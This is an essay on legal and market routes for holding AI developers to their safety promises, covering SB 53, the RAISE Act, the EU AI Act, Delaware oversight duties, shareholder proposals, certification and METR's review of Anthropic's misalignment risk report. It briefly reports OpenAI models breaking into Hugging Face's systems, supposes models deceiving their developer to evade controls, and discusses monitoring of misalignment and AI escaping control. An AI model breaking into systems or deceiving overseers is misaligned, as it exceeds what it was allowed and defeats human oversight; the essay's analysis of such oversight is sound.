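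Statements of principle rarely meet this test. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics while the company was promoting it. The judges read the code as a set of aspirations, not as a factual claim that everyone was following it. The risk of such suits gives companies a reason to keep their principles vague, because promising fairness is safer than telling investors that a dictation program has a gap of at most four percentage points between groups.

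### California's SB 53

California has tried to make precise promises binding for the largest AI developers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework therefore violates state law. The act also prohibits developers from making materially false statements about their compliance, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

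The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* explains. Legislators originally set the maximum at $10 million, and a California Assembly analysis lists the reduction among several late amendments. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Bad publicity would probably hurt the larger company more than the fine.

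The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition does not cover biased hiring tools, chatbots that flirt with children or the storage of intercepted phone calls.

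#### What a framework must contain

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, reviews safeguards before deployment, uses outside assessors, and puts the rest into effect through internal governance practices. The Act sets no minimum standard for most of this. A company could write that its chief executive alone decides what to release, and it would comply as long as it followed that rule.

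SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have prevented Anthropic from relaxing its security standard days before it released Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic could lawfully have published its justification after the release.

Whether a company can be penalized under SB 53 may also depend on which document counts as its framework. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical without first specifying safeguards for that level, it broke a promise in its Preparedness Framework. If only its separate Frontier Governance Framework counts under the law, the breach may carry no penalty.

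In an earlier dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune that the relevant passage was ambiguous and that it had complied. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

#### Which models and incidents count

The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Legislators chose a figure that only the most advanced models would reach, but developers have since learned to build more capable models with less computing. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still have to follow a framework if it had trained or begun training one model above the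 threshold, but it would not have to publish the Act's release reports for models below it.

Developers must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Another late change means that most kinds of incident count only if they involve actual harm. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The break-in would therefore probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it had happened during a test not designed to provoke it.

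#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A company violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, so a covered employee who discovers that her company skipped a promised test can report it without showing such a danger. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), she may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people at the company with authority over her or the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists, although the public learned of Meta's chatbot standards through Reuters.

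Few people qualify for the Act's whistleblower protections. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found a falsified test might have no protection, and late amendments excluded contractors altogether. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics had wanted stronger safeguards.

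The Act has stronger requirements for what happens inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates on each report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Microsoft has not publicly promised such updates for its own channel.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's approach closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act leaves whistleblowing mainly to New York's general labour law, which protects employees, former employees and individual contractors. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks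 and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law because its computing threshold is a tenth as high. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and can show that they have done so by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

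The code's safety chapter is more specific about internal oversight than the California law. Companies that sign must adopt and implement a safety framework and divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

- Oversight, for instance by a risk committee of the board.
- Ownership, by executives who manage the risks day to day.
- Support and monitoring, for instance by a chief risk officer.
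- Assurance, by internal auditors and, where appropriate, outside ones.

Companies send their full frameworks to the Commission and can publish summaries, so the full versions may answer some of the questions that companies have left open in public. Microsoft, for example, may have told the Commission which officers decide on its most capable models. The code also asks companies not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns, and to remind staff of the whistleblower policy every year. An EU directive also protects people, including contractors, who report violations of the AI Act.

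Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, enough to affect a release decision. No such fine is publicly known.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Delaware is the legal home of many large US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. Since a 1996 decision called *Caremark*, its courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's compliance and serious risks. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and then consciously ignored its warnings. Any money recovered goes to the company.

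In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, though safety was central to the business. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two 737 Max crashes, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Shareholders could bring a similar claim if an AI company's directors never asked for safety test results, but no well-known AI case has succeeded on these grounds.

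Most of these suits fail because shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, not just that they made a mistake. Judges are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring a legal duty than for accepting a business risk. SB 53 could strengthen such claims against AI companies because it makes the safety framework a legal duty. Directors who receive quarterly briefings on whistleblowers' reports will also struggle to argue that they didn't know about the problems reported.

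Microsoft is a Washington state company, so Delaware's decisions do not bind the courts that would judge its directors.

### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

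California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property because of such a practice. They can win an order to stop it or the return of their money, but not damages. The nonprofits will probably have to explain what they lost and persuade a judge that a whole line of research is an unfair practice.

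The suit tests corporate promises indirectly. An executive's warning that AI is dangerous is not a commitment to stop building it, and the plaintiffs want much more than compliance with the companies' own frameworks. A narrower case about one broken safety promise would be easier to prove but would achieve less.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders can object without going to court by putting a proposal to a vote. The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a company to include an eligible shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, one proposal asked the board to report on how well the company's human rights due diligence prevented customers from misusing its AI and cloud services. It received 26.34% of the vote (Microsoft, 2025). A proposal for a report on data centres in countries with poor human rights records received 27.48%, and one on the oversight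 of AI data received 13.36%.

The proposals failed because each needed a majority, but winning a quarter of the vote against the board's recommendation shows more than fringe support. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals in 2026 was 27.9%.

Even a majority vote would not have forced Microsoft to change how it screens customers. Shareholders were asked to vote only on requesting a report, and the board could have declined to write one. US state law generally gives directors the power to manage a company, and a company can exclude a shareholder proposal that improperly orders them to act, so shareholders usually phrase proposals as requests. Directors who ignore a majority risk losing votes at the next election, but that threat is remote at Microsoft, where every director won more than 91% of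 the vote in 2025.

ADL (2025), which campaigns against antisemitism, welcomed the proposal's defeat and said the proposal targeted Israel and was aligned with the boycott movement. The proposal covered customers in general, but its supporters relied heavily on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services in arguing for it.

A new version is due for a vote on 8 December 2026. Its text, published by the faith-based group IPJC (2026), adds reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used Microsoft's cloud in its crackdown on immigrants. Microsoft has said it does not believe the agency uses the cloud for mass surveillance, but employees have filed internal ethics reports about this. The filers hold more than $300 million in shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, compared with $80 million the year before, but this is still a tiny part of Microsoft.

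#### What proposals can achieve without winning

Companies sometimes make concessions to avoid a shareholder vote. Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022) describes how investors withdrew a proposal on whether Microsoft's lobbying matched its principles, including those on AI, in return for the company's promise to disclose more about its lobbying.

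An earlier proposal also led Microsoft to hire the law firm Foley Hoag to examine its sales to US police and immigration agencies. In 2023 the firm found no direct evidence that Microsoft's products had caused or contributed to human rights harms, but it made 23 recommendations. One was to consider assessing the company's relationships with military agencies. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, an investors' briefing from 2025, says there has been no public confirmation that Microsoft did so. Two years after that recommendation, journalists reported what Unit 8200 was storing. The recommendation had given investors a useful warning, but they could not make the company act on it.

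#### Shopify and founders' votes

Investors have even less influence where a founder controls many of the votes. In June 2026 shareholders of Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company, rejected a proposal that it pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. The board called this a "solution in search of a problem", according to *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (McLauchlan, 2026). Tobi Lütke, the chief executive, has had about 40% of the voting power since 2022. If he opposes a proposal and everyone votes, it needs more than 83% of the remaining votes to pass.

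Similar campaigns in Canada have had mixed results. The investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct, and shareholders rejected the proposal at nine of them. MÉDAC withdrew some of the other proposals after talking to the companies.

#### The SEC's plan to rescind the rule

Shareholders may soon lose their federal right to put proposals on the ballot. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law (SEC, 2026). State law and each company's own documents would then determine the role of shareholder proposals. The SEC also wants to abolish the public notices that investors use to argue their case when they are not collecting proxy votes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice used one of these notices to criticise Microsoft's summary of the Unit 8200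 investigation.

The rule was still in force in early December, and McRitchie was urging Congress to oppose the plan (*Lobby Day*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center (Mr. CorpGov, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). After that, the company could have much more control over what its investors vote on.

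Microsoft has already used its control over the ballot to exclude a 2025 shareholder proposal for an independent chairman. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) reports that the company did so without the SEC's written support, which companies normally obtain first. Microsoft had asked for it in August, but the agency had not replied when the government shut down in October. The proposal would have let shareholders vote on Satya Nadella's dual role as chairman and chief executive.

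### Certification and outside review

Companies can also pay outsiders to check them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certification auditor looks for a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a process for correcting failures. The organisation chooses from a list of 38 controls and must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, and Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

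The auditor certifies the management system rather than the product. For the dictation program, she would check whether the team had set a fairness target, recorded its results and followed its own procedure after missing the target, but she would not decide whether a five-point gap between groups was acceptable. The company also chooses and pays the auditor and decides which products to include. A certificate is still better evidence than a company's description of itself, particularly as evidence that somebody keeps the records. The worst direct consequence of failing is usually losing the certificate, which matters mainly if customers insist on one.

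In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but for a different reason. It thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If that is right, the risk could stop being low as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps every procedure in place.

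METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had a monitoring procedure could have missed this weakness.

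METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop a release. Its review is also not evidence of a false statement under SB 53, because METR agreed with the overall conclusion. But directors, customers and regulators can now ask Anthropic about particular weaknesses, which is difficult when only the company has seen the evidence.

### Whether legal duties only produce paperwork

The table sets out the main routes as they stood in early December 2026.

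| Route | Trigger | Who can act | Penalty | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | A claim likely to mislead consumers | The FTC | An order, then fines for breaking it | IntelliVision's claims about bias |
| Securities law | A materially false statement to investors | The SEC, or investors who lost money | Fines or damages | Two investment advisers |
| California's SB 53 | Breaking one's own framework, or misstating compliance | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No publicly known penalty |
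| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breaking duties that the code helps companies meet | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No publicly known fine |
| Delaware oversight duty | Bad-faith failure to oversee | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Payment to the company | Boeing, but no well-known AI case |
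| California's unfair competition law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | Prosecutors, or people who lost money or property | A court order or repayment, and fines in prosecutors' cases | The Public Citizen suit, with no known ruling |
| Shareholder proposal | A request from an eligible shareholder | Shareholders | None | 26% support at Microsoft in 2025 |
| Certification | The company's own request | An auditor it hires | Loss of the certificate | Anthropic and Microsoft hold certificates |

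Several of these routes reward good records more directly than good decisions. A board can defend itself against an oversight claim by creating a committee, meeting regularly and keeping minutes, even if the committee never changes a release. A developer can satisfy much of SB 53 with a framework that commits it to very little. The likely result is means–ends decoupling, in which companies follow every procedure without making their products safer.

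Supporters of these laws reply that governments do not yet know enough to write better ones. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that rules made too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. AEI also considers compulsory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Employees and prosecutors can also use the documents legally, by comparing a dated promise with what the company did.

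That defence depends on somebody making the comparison. Ziosi acknowledges that California needs better ways to evaluate AI and enough information about serious incidents. A July 2025 draft of the bill would have met part of this need by requiring yearly outside audits of companies' compliance from 2030, according to the California Assembly, but legislators dropped the audits. The state now receives regular summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, but it depends largely on whistleblowers and outside researchers to find out whether the summaries are accurate.

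Companies may also respond to legal enforcement by promising less. Anthropic replaced many of its firm commitments in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made it unlawful for large developers to break their own frameworks. The timing does not prove a connection, since Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason for the change and other companies had weakened their promises before the law existed. But a law that punishes broken promises without setting minimum requirements gives a company's lawyers a good reason to delete its most demanding promises.
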